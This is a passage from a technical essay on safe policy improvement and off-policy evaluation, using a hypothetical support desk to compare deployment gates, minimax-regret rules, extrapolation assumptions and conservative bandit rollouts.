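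The method puts an interval around the probability of each possible next situation, wide enough that there is at least a 90% chance that every interval contains the true probability. It then computes each action's risk under the worst probabilities within those intervals, assuming the safest choices afterwards. A shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds a limit, such as 20%, and divides the probability that the baseline gave to blocked actions equally among the allowed ones. SPIBB then improves on this shielded baseline.

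In four simulated tasks, each repeated 1,000 times, the shield generally improved both average and worst-case results on small logs. On larger logs, results with and without the shield tended to converge. In the largest task, a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 situations, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size.

Galesloot and colleagues assume that the operator knows which situations are unsafe and which transitions are possible. With small logs, the results probably depend heavily on this knowledge. Frozen Lake, another of the tasks, is an 8 × 8 grid with holes in the ice, where each move has up to three outcomes. After ten records of a move, the interval around each outcome's probability extends about 0.69 in either direction, so the worst case depends mostly on whether the move can lead to a hole at all.

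The 20% limit applies to each action separately, regardless of risks already taken. A policy that took a risk of almost 20% at each of five decisions would stay safe only about a third of the time, yet the shield would allow every step. Where no action meets the limit, the method allows the actions that come closest, and its proof no longer applies. The improvement guarantee compares the new policy with the shielded baseline instead of the one the operator has been running. The count thresholds were 3 and 7.

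## Why the burden of proof falls on the new policy

The support desk's gate limits how often it admits a policy worse than the baseline, but not how often it rejects a better one. Part of this imbalance comes from sparse data, and the rest comes from the decision rule, which an operator could change without collecting new records.

### Two kinds of error

A gate can admit a candidate that is worse than the baseline (a type I error) or reject one that is better (a type II error). The table shows how often each error would happen with the desk's 10,000 tickets, plain importance weighting and the normal bound. The last column multiplies the chance of each error by the loss it would cause.

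| Candidate | True gain over the baseline | Chance of passing | Chance of a wrong decision | Average loss per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | −0.010 | 0.03% | 0.03% | almost 0 |
| 20 points moved from A to B | 0.020 | 85% | 15% | 0.003 |
| Always B | 0.090 | 97% | 3% | 0.003 |
| Always C | 0.190 | 11% | 89% | 0.17 |
| Always D | 0.340 | 0% | 100% | 0.34 |

With about ten C tickets, no rule could evaluate C reliably. A rule that ignored uncertainty and admitted any candidate whose estimate beat 0.6101 would admit "always C" on 69% of logs, compared with 11% for the gate. But if C really solved just under 61% of tickets, that rule would wrongly admit it on about 41% of logs, compared with 2% for the gate. The log limits how low both error rates can be at once, and the decision rule sets the balance between them.

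Any rule admits "always D" equally often whether D is excellent or useless, so the chance of rejecting an excellent D and the chance of admitting a useless one add up to 100%. The gate rejects "always D" every time, which makes the first chance 100% and the second zero.

Error rates also ignore how much is lost when each error occurs. The economist Charles Manski raises this objection to the use of hypothesis tests in drug approval. In *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (2007), he argues that regulators should treat the two errors symmetrically and consider the size of the loss. Wrongly admitting a C that is almost as good as the baseline loses almost nothing. Depending on C's success rate, the gate's average loss could be as high as 0.27 per ticket, which would happen if C solved every ticket. The rule that ignores uncertainty has an average loss of at most about 0.06 per ticket.

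Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, works out what preferences would justify the usual tests. If only the number of errors matters, a 5% test makes sense for someone who considers a wrong admission 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection. If the size of each loss matters too, they would have to weight losses from wrong admissions 102 times as heavily as losses from wrong rejections to justify a 5% test, and 970 times as heavily to justify a 1% test. Someone who weighted them three times as heavily would use a 34% test.

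### Three rules for an untried action

Suppose the desk can send any share s of its tickets to D and handle the rest under the baseline. The desk knows that the baseline solves 61.01% of tickets and that D's success rate is between 0% and 100%.

The *worst-case rule*, also called maximin, chooses the share with the best worst outcome. D might solve nothing, so the rule gives it no tickets. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) proves that in a broad class of problems, it is optimal under this criterion to keep the status quo whatever the data show. A deployment gate is less extreme. It allows a 5% risk of error, so it can admit "always B", but it rejects "always D", as the worst-case rule does.

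*Regret* is the difference between what the desk achieves and what it would have achieved had it known D's success rate. Under the *minimax-regret rule*, the desk chooses the share that makes the largest possible regret as small as possible. The derivation follows Manski.

If D is worse than the baseline, the desk regrets the tickets it sent to D. The worst case is a success rate of zero, with a regret of 0.6101 × s. If D is better, the desk regrets the tickets it did not send there. The worst case is then a success rate of 1, with a regret of 0.3899 × (1 − s). The first amount rises with s and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

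0.6101 × s = 0.3899 × (1 − s), which gives s = 0.3899.

The rule sends 39% of tickets to D, and the largest possible regret is about 0.24. In general, if the baseline's value is V₀ and the new action's value lies between L and U, with V₀ somewhere in between, the share is

s = (U − V₀) / (U − L).

An *expected-value rule* starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses the operator's beliefs about D's success rate. The rule sends every ticket to D if the prior's average is above 0.6101 and none if it is below. If the operator considers every success rate equally likely, the average is 0.5 and D gets no tickets. An operator who expects D to resemble A, B and C, whose average rate is 0.70, would send it every ticket. The log has no data on D, so it can't be used to decide between these priors.

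| Rule | Share of tickets for D | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0% | 0.39 |
| Minimax regret | 39% | 0.24 |
| Expected value, prior average below 0.6101 | 0% | 0.39 |
| Expected value, prior average above 0.6101 | 100% | 0.61 |

The 39% share assumes that the desk can split its tickets between the baseline and D. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) finds that when planners must treat everyone alike, minimax regret favors the new treatment only if its share would be at least one half with splitting allowed. A desk that had to use one policy for every ticket would therefore keep the baseline even under this symmetric rule, because the possible loss from D (0.61) exceeds the possible gain (0.39). If the baseline solved only 40% of tickets, the desk would switch entirely to D under the same rule, without any evidence that D works.

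Splitting cases between policies has an ethical drawback when the cases are people. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) imagines a fatal disease with two possible treatments, exactly one of which works. Giving each treatment to half the population guarantees that half survive, while giving everyone the same treatment saves either everyone or nobody. Manski accepts that one can reasonably argue for either choice. Splitting the population gives everyone the same chance of each treatment beforehand, but identical patients then receive different treatments.

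Statisticians often discard a rule if another does at least as well in every possible situation and better in some. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that this test eliminates no rules in their setting when, for some range of results, the data don't determine which option is better. Even minimax regret can fail to select a single rule. When ignorance is large enough, infinitely many rules achieve the same lowest maximum regret, and they can give different shares for the same data.

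### Comparing both policies under the same conditions

Some rejections come from comparing a candidate's worst case with the baseline's best case, although the two could never occur together. Suppose half of the desk's tickets will soon concern a new product, and the desk has no records for it. The baseline and a candidate would both send these tickets to A, but the candidate would send all the others to B. If A fails on every new ticket, the candidate's value is 0.35. If A solves them all, the baseline's value is about 0.81. A gate that compared these values would reject the candidate, even though the candidate is better by about 0.045 however A performs on the new product.

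Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, propose comparing the policies within each possible world. Write ξ for one possible description of the environment. The stricter standard test requires

lowest value of the candidate over all ξ ≥ highest value of the baseline over all ξ.

Under *robust baseline regret*, the operator instead finds the smallest value, over all ξ, of

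candidate's value under ξ − baseline's value under ξ,

and looks for the policy that makes this worst-case difference as large as possible. Uncertainty that affects both policies equally cancels out. In one of their examples, the optimal policy is worth −9 at worst and the baseline +10 at best, so the standard test rejects the optimal policy. Its advantage is +1 in every possible world, so the new criterion admits it. When uncertainty is large, even the baseline can fail the standard test against itself.

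The criterion can also favor a mixture of two new actions. In another example with two possible worlds, one action improves on the baseline by 1 in the first world and by 0 in the second, while the other does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing each half the time guarantees an average improvement of 0.5.

Finding the best policy under this criterion is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. Petrik and colleagues therefore use an approximation that assumes the effects of the baseline's actions are known exactly. In a simulated grid task with few samples, the approximation did much better than the other methods they tested.

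None of this helps D, because the desk already knows the baseline's value to within about one percentage point, which leaves little shared uncertainty to cancel. Petrik and colleagues prove that when the effects of the baseline's actions are known exactly, their criterion is equivalent to maximizing worst-case value. The worst-case difference for "always D" is −0.61, so the operator again rejects it.

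### Reasons to favor the baseline

A common argument for caution is that some harm is irreversible. Minimax regret can account for this through the lower limit L. Suppose D might delete customers' accounts, and the desk considers a deletion as bad as losing ten solved tickets. Then L is −10, and D's share falls from 39% to 0.3899/11, or about 3.5%. The possibility of severe harm therefore justifies a much smaller share, even when wrong admissions get no extra weight.

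This works only if the harm is proportional to the share of tickets sent to D. Manski gives carbon emissions as a counterexample, because emissions from any one source affect the climate everywhere. If a single ticket sent to D could bring down the system for all customers, limiting D to 3.5% of tickets would not limit the damage to 3.5% of customers. In that situation, the case for excluding D until there is outside evidence is much stronger.

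The baseline also has a record, which is most useful for ruling out rare disasters. If a kind of disaster has never occurred in 10,000 tickets under the baseline, the operator can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3 in 10,000, provided conditions stay the same. Ten C tickets without that disaster would show only that its rate under C is below about 26%. But a long record is not by itself a reason to prefer the baseline on average performance. In the minimax-regret calculation, D still received 39% of tickets, even though the baseline's value was assumed to be known exactly and D's not at all.

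A stronger reason is that people who propose new policies may gain from approval even if the policies are bad. In Tetenov's model, the proposer knows whether a policy is good and has to pay for a trial before the regulator decides. If the trial costs c and approval brings the proposer b, testing a bad policy is unprofitable when its chance of passing is below c/b. A strict test can therefore deter proposers from submitting bad policies.

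Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, estimates the ratio of trial cost to profit for the last stage of drug trials. With an average trial cost of $119.2 million and an average profit of $802 million, a test at a significance level of about 14.9% would deter firms from testing drugs they know to be ineffective. For drugs in the top tenth by sales, which sell about 5.5 times as much as the average, the level is 2.7%. The usual 5% is too strict for the average drug and too lenient for the top tenth. These levels suit a regulator who expects almost all potential proposals to be bad. In the same model, a regulator with a less pessimistic prior always chooses a more lenient test.

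The argument is a strong reason not to give untested actions a large share by default. Under minimax regret, a vendor who knew that D was useless would still receive 39% of the desk's tickets, and a trial would only put that share at risk. Manski takes a new drug's invention as given and leaves open how his rule would affect what firms develop. The argument gives less support to a strict gate on existing logs, where testing another candidate costs almost nothing and the ratio c/b is therefore close to zero. No practical error rate would deter a vendor in that case, so the operator has to limit how many candidates each vendor can submit.

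### What rejection costs

The baseline leaves about 3,900 of every 10,000 tickets unsolved. A rejected candidate might have solved some of them, but the gate's error rate covers only the risk of admitting a worse policy. During the AIDS crisis, activists made a similar complaint about drug regulation, arguing that slow, inflexible approval by the US Food and Drug Administration endangered sick patients. Siegel and Roberts endorsed this argument in *Reforming FDA Policy* and wanted regulators to weigh delays along with the risks of early access.

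How much this matters depends on how good the baseline is. If the baseline solved 95% of tickets, D could add at most 5 percentage points, and the minimax-regret share would be 5%. If it solved 10%, the share would be 90%. A gate with a fixed 5% error rate doesn't adjust for the baseline's success rate and rejects "always D" in both cases.

Manski points out that wrong drug rejections are commonly permanent because nobody uses the rejected drug and no further data appear, whereas regulators eventually correct some wrong approvals by monitoring patients. At the support desk, the gate rejects D because the log has no D tickets, so the baseline stays in place and the next log has no D tickets either. The gate can repeat this forever without exceeding its permitted error rate.

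Admitting a good policy can have the same effect. Under its baseline, the desk would eventually log enough C tickets for "always C" to pass. If the gate admits "always B" first, the desk stops using C. Its success rate rises to 0.70, but it may never collect the evidence it needs to reach 0.80 with C, let alone 0.95 with D.

Manski's remedy is to recalculate the minimax-regret share as results arrive. In his hypothetical example, patients live an average of 3.5 of the next five years with the standard treatment and 4.3 with a new drug, but at first the planner knows only that the drug's figure is between 0 and 5. The drug initially goes to 30% of patients. Its share dips to 28% after a year, then rises to 35%, 50% and 98%, and reaches 100% in year five. A planner who used minimax regret to choose one treatment for everyone at the start would have kept the old treatment, and without a trial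 nobody would have discovered that the drug adds an average of 0.8 years.

The blog Healthcare Economist objected that limiting a beneficial drug would be hard to justify, and asked why anyone should sell a potentially harmful one at all. But the planner has to choose a share before knowing whether the drug is beneficial or harmful. The blog's other objection, that the longer trials Manski wants would make drug development more expensive, is harder to answer.

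A share far smaller than 30% or 39% is enough to end the lock-in. Manski notes that even a small share of a large population is a large treatment group. A desk that rejects his case for splitting tickets under uncertainty could still send D a few tickets to find out whether it works.

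## Assumptions that extend the evidence beyond logged actions

Without new data, an operator can certify an untried action such as D only with an assumption that rules out D being useless. Several methods do this by assuming a particular relationship between the missing results and the logged ones. The operator can use the log to test such an assumption only where the log has data.

The gate's error rate does not include the risk that an assumption it relies on is false. Suppose δ = 0.05, the assumption fails for one bad candidate in ten, and those candidates always pass. The gate can then admit up to 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5% of bad candidates.

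### Similar cases have similar results

Khan and colleagues narrow the worst-case interval by assuming that an action's average reward changes gradually from one situation to the next. Write μ(x) for that average in situation x, and d(x, x′) for the distance between two situations. The function μ is *Lipschitz* with constant L if, for every pair of situations,

|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′).

If the log covers the action in x′ but not in x, then μ(x) is at least μ(x′) − L × d(x, x′). Each covered situation gives a lower limit of this kind, and the analyst uses the highest one, or the lowest possible reward if that is higher. The lower end of the candidate's interval is the identified part of its value plus these limits, averaged over its uncovered decisions. The upper end is calculated the same way, with the directions reversed. Khan and colleagues prove that no tighter interval is possible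 under this assumption, even with unlimited data.

Suppose tickets' difficulty scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The desk sends tickets with scores up to 0.6 to B and harder ones to A. B's success rate falls linearly from 82% at score 0 to 70% at score 0.6, while A solves 60% of the harder tickets. The candidate sends every ticket to B. The identified part of its value is 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.456, and the baseline's value is 0.456 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.696.

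For a harder ticket, the best evidence about B comes from score 0.6. B's rate at score x is therefore at least 0.70 − L × (x − 0.6). The harder tickets are on average 0.2 away from that score, so the candidate's value is at least

0.456 + 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.2 × L) = 0.736 − 0.08 × L.

| L | Candidate's value, from | to | Certain to match the baseline's 0.696? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.720 | 0.752 | Yes |
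| 0.5 | 0.696 | 0.776 | Yes, just |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.811 | No |
| No limit | 0.456 | 0.856 | No |

The log rules out any L below 0.2, because B's success rate falls that fast on the easier tickets. Ignoring sampling error, the verdict changes at L = 0.5. The operator therefore has to judge whether B's success rate could fall more than two and a half times as fast on hard tickets as on easy ones.

Suppose the desk keeps B away from hard tickets because those with scores above 0.7 need a permission that B's staff lack, so B would solve none of them. The candidate's true value is then about 0.525, but the log is unchanged, so a gate that assumed L = 0.5 would admit the candidate.

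Khan and colleagues also consider assuming only the direction of an effect, for example that success never rises with difficulty. That would cap B's rate on harder tickets at 70% but leave its lower limit at zero, so it would not help this candidate pass. Neither assumption helps with D, which has no records in any situation.

### Two tests of the smoothness bound

Khan and colleagues tested their method on two data sets where they could check the results. The first was a yeast data set with 1,299 observations, eight covariates and four classes. Each policy guessed an observation's class and earned a reward of 1 if it was correct. The logging policy copied the candidate policy, except that it never made guesses to which the candidate gave a probability below 5%.

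With samples of 10,000, the intervals contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 99.2% of runs without a smoothness assumption, 96.9% with L = 3 and 9.5% with L = 2. With L = 1, no run produced a valid interval, because the fitted success rates varied faster than L = 1 allows. With samples of up to 4,000, the fitted rates never varied too fast for L = 2, so the absence of such a violation in a small log is weak evidence that L is large enough.

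On a simplified version of the data, with each covariate reduced to yes or no and L = 1, the average interval was 0.0031 wide with 1,000 observations and 0.0017 with 3,000. An earlier method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which also allows for error in the fitted rates, gave intervals 40% to 60% wider. The smoothness assumption probably contributed little here, because any two different yes-or-no profiles are at least 1 apart, and at that distance L = 1 allows their success rates to differ by as much as 1.

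The second data set covered one hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site chose the featured article at random. Khan and colleagues simulated a more selective logging policy that showed some users only the half of the articles expected to do best. The candidates lifted this restriction for some of those users, so between 4.3% and 16.8% of visits lacked overlap. With L = 1, the intervals were 91.5% narrower than the worst-case intervals for the candidate with the smallest change and 73.5% narrower for the one with the largest. A candidate would choose a withheld article on about half of the affected visits, which implies that the widths fell from roughly 0.02 to 0.002 and from 0.08 to 0.02, respectively.

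Khan and colleagues advise against choosing L in advance. They suggest working out how smooth the results would have to be to guarantee that a policy meets its requirement. For example, one of the Yahoo candidates was sure to reach a click rate of at least 4.5% as long as L was at most 0.5. This assumption seems mild, because it still allows a difference of 0.1 in one user characteristic to change the click rate by five percentage points, which is more than the required rate itself.

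A gate would also need a margin for sampling error, but Khan and colleagues leave confidence intervals for their bounds to future work. This error shrinks more slowly with more covariates. Their convergence rate implies that reducing the mean squared error by a factor of ten takes about 30 times as much data with one covariate and 100,000 times as much with eight.

### Sharing records between situations

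SPIBB copies the baseline wherever an action has too few records. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) reduces the number of such cases by pooling records. Its method, parametric SPIBB, requires the operator to know which actions in which situations share the same outcome probabilities, but not what those probabilities are. It estimates the chance of an outcome by dividing the number of times the outcome occurred in the pool by the total number of pooled records.

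One of their tasks is the 25-square grid from the original SPIBB experiments, where the chance of slipping is the same everywhere. With a threshold of 200, standard SPIBB needs 200 records of a particular move in a particular square before it can change that move's probability there. With pooling, 200 records in total are enough for all 100 combinations of square and move, including any that the baseline never used.

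If the operator is wrong about what is shared, more data make the problem worse, because the wrong estimate looks more certain. The desk, for example, sends billing tickets to A and technical tickets to B. An operator who assumes that B works equally well on both would count thousands of technical tickets as evidence about how B handles billing. If B's staff have no access to billing records, that estimate is wrong, and a longer log would not correct it.

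Engelen and colleagues also *prune* actions that cannot be part of an optimal policy. For each action, they calculate the most the agent could earn if every later chance event had its best outcome. They remove the action if this is less than the agent could guarantee in the same situation even if every chance event had its worst outcome. In one example, an action earns at best about −182, while the agent can guarantee 0 without it.

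Pruning needs only the rewards and a list of the situations each action could lead to, not logged data. If the list omits a good outcome, the method may discard the best action. A more exact version was impractical. One solver took six hours to find that it could not prune any actions in the 25-square grid, and another had not finished after twelve hours.

They tested pooling and pruning on five simulated tasks, with 1,024 runs per setting.

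| Task | Situations | Did pooling help? | Did pruning help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 | Yes | No |
| Resource gathering | 376 | Yes | No |
| Pac-Man | 498 | No shared probabilities | Yes |
| Taxi | 501 | Yes | Yes |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1,321 | Yes | No |

The paper's abstract claims a gain in data efficiency of "multiple orders of magnitude", and its conclusion gives the gain as two orders of magnitude. Pooling reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100 in Gridworld and rock-paper-scissors. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's choice depends only on the player's previous move, so nine probabilities describe the opponent in every situation. These gains depend on the pooled situations really sharing the same probabilities, which they did by design in all the tasks with sharing.

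In three tasks, some runs ended with a policy worse than the baseline, and the losses were larger with pooling than with standard SPIBB because one unlucky estimate affected many situations at once. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced this effect in rock-paper-scissors. Engelen and colleagues note that all the losses were within their guarantee's limit. But with a threshold of 200 in that game, the limit is a loss of about 41. The game has 20 rounds worth between −1 and 1 each, so two policies can differ by at most 40, and any possible loss would fall within the limit.

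### Models of the missing results

The correction that doubly robust estimators apply to a reward model, q̂, has this form:

V̂ = average over tickets of [Σ π(a | xᵢ) × q̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ × (rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))].

The sum is the model's prediction of the candidate's reward on ticket i. The second term is the model's error on the action the desk actually took, multiplied by the importance weight. If overlap holds and the weights are correct, these corrections cancel the model's errors on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor. If the model is correct, the corrections average zero even if the weights are wrong. The name refers to these two ways of getting an unbiased estimate.

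Suppose the model predicts 0.50 for B, which actually solves 70% of its tickets, and 0.90 for D. For the candidate that uses each half the time, the prediction is 0.70. The correction adds 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.10, which raises the estimate to 0.80. This fixes the prediction for B but not for D. If D solved no tickets, the candidate's true value would be 0.35.

The usual standard error would not reflect any error in the model's prediction. For "always D", every logged ticket has a weight of zero, so the estimate is the model's prediction and its apparent standard error is zero.

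Tamano's method, DOLCE, calculates weights from an earlier record of each case. Suppose a guideline forbids a drug for patients whose kidneys are failing. Among patients whose charts looked alike a month ago, some have since developed kidney failure and others have received the drug. The drug therefore had a positive probability given last month's chart, so the weights are finite. The estimate is unbiased if the reward model's error depends only on the earlier chart and the treatment, not on the patient's current condition. An analyst can check this among patients who took the drug, but none of them had failing kidneys. The guideline probably exists because the drug affects patients with failing kidneys differently.

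For longer episodes, *Bootstrapping with Models* combines the bootstrap with a model of the environment. The analyst fits a model to each resampled log, simulates the candidate policy in that model, and takes the fifth percentile of the average returns as an approximate 95% lower bound. The method does not need the logging policy's probabilities, so it may be the only way to get a confidence interval from records of doctors' decisions.

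The bootstrap measures how much the estimate depends on chance variation in the log, but resampling a log with no D tickets always produces another log with none. With the earlier straight-line model fitted to the individual tickets, the bootstrap gives "always D" a lower bound of about 0.83, well above the threshold of 0.6101. The policy would pass even at a desk where D never works.

*Bootstrapping with Models* separates errors caused by missing data from errors caused by choosing the wrong kind of model. An analyst can make the first kind safer by assuming bad results for unlogged actions, as the paper did in its mountain car test. The paper recommends detecting the second kind by testing the model's predictions on held-out episodes, with more weight on episodes the candidate is likely to produce. This test cannot detect errors about D, because D is also missing from the held-out episodes.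 The paper also derives a bound on the model's bias, but the bound is too loose to use as a safety margin.

A variant in the same paper bootstraps a doubly robust estimate, so the error from a wrong model vanishes as data accumulate, provided overlap holds. On small logs, its estimates are biased toward the logging policy's value. This does little harm in a gate that requires an improvement on that policy, because a worse candidate's estimate is too high but usually still below the logging policy's value.

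### Features that actions have in common

In a catalogue of thousands of items, most actions have few or no records. Reward models then risk large extrapolation errors, according to *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026). *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) lets actions share evidence through features such as a film's genre. The importance weight is the probability of a feature under the candidate policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. The log must include every feature the candidate would produce, but not every action.

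Suppose A sends a written reply, C opens a chat, and B and D both lead to a phone call. Phone calls make up 9.9% of the log and 100% of the tickets under "always D", so each B ticket gets a weight of 10.1. "Always D" then has an estimate of 0.70 and a normal bound of 0.658, the same as "always B", and passes the gate.

The method assumes that an action affects the reward only through its features, so in this example a call from D must work exactly as well as a call from B. If D's calls come from a number that customers' phones block, D solves nothing, but the gate still admits it because of B's results. Comparing the success rates of two logged actions that share a feature could refute the assumption, but B is the only logged action that leads to a call.

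Saito and Joachims acknowledge that the assumption is hard to verify. They show that when it fails, the bias is larger for candidates that differ more from the logging policy. More detailed features make the assumption more plausible but reduce how much data actions can share, and features that identify every action would bring back the original problem. They suggest deliberately leaving out some relevant features, since the estimate may become more accurate overall if its variance falls by more than its bias rises. This is risky in a gate because its confidence bound usually accounts for variance but not bias.

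When nobody can specify good features by hand, an analyst can learn them from the log, as in *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023). This helps with rarely logged actions, but the analyst could not learn from the desk's log what D has in common with B.

*Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) treats a new action as a new combination of familiar features. Its example is video thumbnails, which vary in the characters shown and in the size and position of the title. If each feature adds a fixed amount to the click rate, the logged combinations determine the rates of those that weren't logged. Suppose a thumbnail of a child has a click rate of 4% with a small title and 6% with a large one, and a thumbnail of a man with a small title has a rate of 5%. The large title adds 2 points, so the man with a large title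 should have a rate of 7%. The prediction fails if the large title covers the man's face.

Their method can weaken this assumption by allowing such interactions within chosen groups of features, but the log must then contain more combinations of those features. They combine this estimator with a doubly robust one and use a weight to control how readily the learner picks new actions. In their experiments, the method chose new actions effectively while keeping overall performance satisfactory, whereas most existing methods could not choose new actions at all. It searches for good policies but does not provide the lower confidence bound that a gate would need.

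### Evidence from outside the log

An operator can test an extrapolation method by hiding an action that the log does cover. Suppose the operator hides the B tickets and draws a straight line through the success rates of A and C. The line predicts B's success rate of 0.70 exactly. But the method would pass this test even if D, which the log does not cover, never solved a ticket.

Knowing how the actions work gives better support for these assumptions. If two machines have the same motor, an engineer has a reason to pool their failure records. A customer support manager who knows that B and D use the same staff, scripts and phone line has a reason to expect similar results from both. The manager may also know whether D is missing from the log because it is new or because staff expected it to do badly.

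Past launches also provide evidence. An operator who has added 30 actions can compare the prediction made before each launch with the result. If no prediction was more than 10 percentage points too high, a similar margin for D would be reasonable, provided that D is not a new kind of action.

Records from elsewhere can include the missing action. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) describes work that uses logs from several countries or hospitals when the policy in one of them never varied. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) addresses both this problem and new actions. Suppose another desk has handled 200 tickets with D and solved 190. The normal 95% lower bound on D's success rate there is about 0.925. "Always D" would then match the first desk's baseline unless D's success rate was at least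 31 percentage points lower at the first desk than at the second. An operator might accept that assumption for two desks with the same software and similar customers, but could not confirm it from the first desk's log.

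## How a limited rollout supplies the missing data

The first desk can find out how well D works for its own customers by sending D a few tickets. If the desk picks those tickets at random, sending even a small share of its tickets to D limits how uncertain the estimate for "always D" can be.

### Why a small share is enough

Suppose the desk gives a random share ε of its tickets to the candidate policy π and handles the rest under the baseline π₀. The new log then comes from a mixture of the two policies:

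π_mix(a | x) = (1 − ε) × π₀(a | x) + ε × π(a | x).

As with the mixed logs described earlier, π_mix is at least ε × π, so no importance weight w = π / π_mix can exceed 1/ε. Statisticians call π_mix a *defensive mixture*, and *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) derives the same cap. The average squared weight, Σ π_mix × w², equals Σ π × w, which is the average weight under π and so is also at most 1/ε. The effective sample size is n divided by the average squared weight, so it is at least ε × n.

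The argument holds whatever the baseline does. It also holds for long episodes, provided the desk assigns whole customers to the candidate.

The table shows what a separate 1% rollout of each candidate would add to a log of 10,000 tickets. It gives normal 95% bounds, computed with plain weighting on a typical log.

| Candidate | Effective size without rollout | With 1% rollout | Bound without rollout | With 1% rollout |
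|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 990 | 1,080 | 0.658 | 0.660 |
| Always C | 10 | 110 | 0.335 | 0.660 |
| Always D | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.790 |

"Always C" and "always D" now easily pass the threshold of 0.6101. The rollout makes almost no difference to "always B", because the baseline already supplied 990 B tickets.

The bound for D is still much lower than 100 trials could support. The plain estimate also depends on how many D tickets the log happens to contain, so it is only about as accurate as five direct trials. The desk can avoid this by choosing exactly 100 tickets at random for D, which raises the normal bound to 0.91. (With only about five failures the normal approximation is rough, and an exact binomial bound is 0.90.)

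*Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) proves that fixing the number of records from each policy, rather than leaving it to chance, never makes the estimate less accurate. For logs where the numbers were left to chance, the paper gives a correction that uses each policy's known probabilities to remove the error from having too many or too few records from one policy. With the best choice of correction, the estimate is at least as accurate as one that uses only the candidate's own records.

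### What the trial costs

If D solved none of its 100 tickets, the desk would lose the 61 successes the baseline would have had. At D's true success rate, the desk gains 34 successes over the baseline.

A strict gate would not allow the trial, since its calculation must treat D as solving nothing. Collecting the missing data through a 1% trial therefore requires a tolerance of about 0.0061 per ticket, or 61 successes per 10,000 tickets.

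The same budget allows fewer trials if the possible harm is worse. If a deleted account counts as ten lost successes and D might delete one on every ticket, a budget of 61 successes would allow about six D tickets.

### Earning the budget

A tolerance over 10,000 tickets does not limit when the losses occur, so the desk could send its first 100 tickets to D and solve none of them. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) requires the limit to hold at every moment. In a *bandit* problem, the learner chooses repeatedly and sees only the result of the option it picked. The paper's example is a company that wants to try new versions of its website but must never fall more than 10% behind the revenue of the old one.

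Let κ be the fraction of the baseline's reward that the operator is willing to give up. After every ticket t, the expected total so far must satisfy

total reward ≥ (1 − κ) × V₀ × t.

The budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. Each ticket handled under the baseline adds κ × V₀ to it, which is 0.0061 at the support desk with κ = 1%. A ticket sent to D might bring nothing, which would reduce the budget by 0.604. The desk therefore has to handle 99 tickets under the baseline before it can try D once, the same 1% share as before.

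The pace changes as evidence comes in. Once D's lower confidence bound is above 0.604, sending more tickets to D adds to the budget. Other actions can also add to it. If the desk has switched to "always B", with its certified bound of 0.658, each ticket adds at least 0.054, so 12 tickets add enough for one trial of an untried action.

Wu and colleagues compare two algorithms. BudgetFirst uses the baseline until its total reward is far enough above the limit to cover the worst losses expected from all later exploration, then explores without checking the limit. At each step, Conservative UCB finds the option with the highest plausible reward, computes a lower confidence bound on the total reward after trying it, and uses the baseline instead if that bound is below the limit.

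"Conservative Bandits" proves that the limit multiplies BudgetFirst's worst-case regret but only adds to Conservative UCB's. With K alternatives, the added regret is proportional to K / (κ × V₀), apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving κ doubles it. No algorithm can avoid regret of this order in the worst case, even if the limit has to hold only at the end.

In their simulation, the baseline had an average reward of 0.5, one alternative had 0.6 and three had 0.4. With κ = 10%, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as an algorithm with no limit. However, *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that algorithms of this kind often use the baseline for a very long time before they explore. A version given the true budget did almost as well as unlimited exploration, so most of the delay came from cautious estimates of the budget rather than the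 limit itself.

Using the baseline lets the operator explore later but may teach them little. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) points out that data from the baseline may inform the operator about only a narrow part of the problem. At the desk, the operator learns nothing about D from those 99 tickets.

The limit above also applies to expected reward, so actual results can still fall behind the baseline through bad luck. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead puts the limit on actual rewards, in a setting where the baseline's reward is a known constant. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that when chance affects both the learner's and the baseline's rewards, no learner can guarantee that it will never earn less than the baseline would have.

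A percentage limit also lets the total loss grow forever. With κ = 1%, the desk could be 6,101 successes behind after a million tickets. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead limits the expected total loss against a fixed baseline to an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. It relies on a baseline that takes each action some of the time, so baseline data are useful for learning. The desk's baseline would qualify only if it first gave D a small share of tickets.

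### Certifying one policy after another

Daedalus, the incremental version of the 2015 procedure, uses each policy that passes to collect data for the next test. Thomas and colleagues start with a list that contains only the initial policy and then repeat a cycle:

1. Run the policy on the list with the highest estimated value for a fixed number of episodes.
2. Put one fifth of the new episodes in the training set and the rest in the test set.
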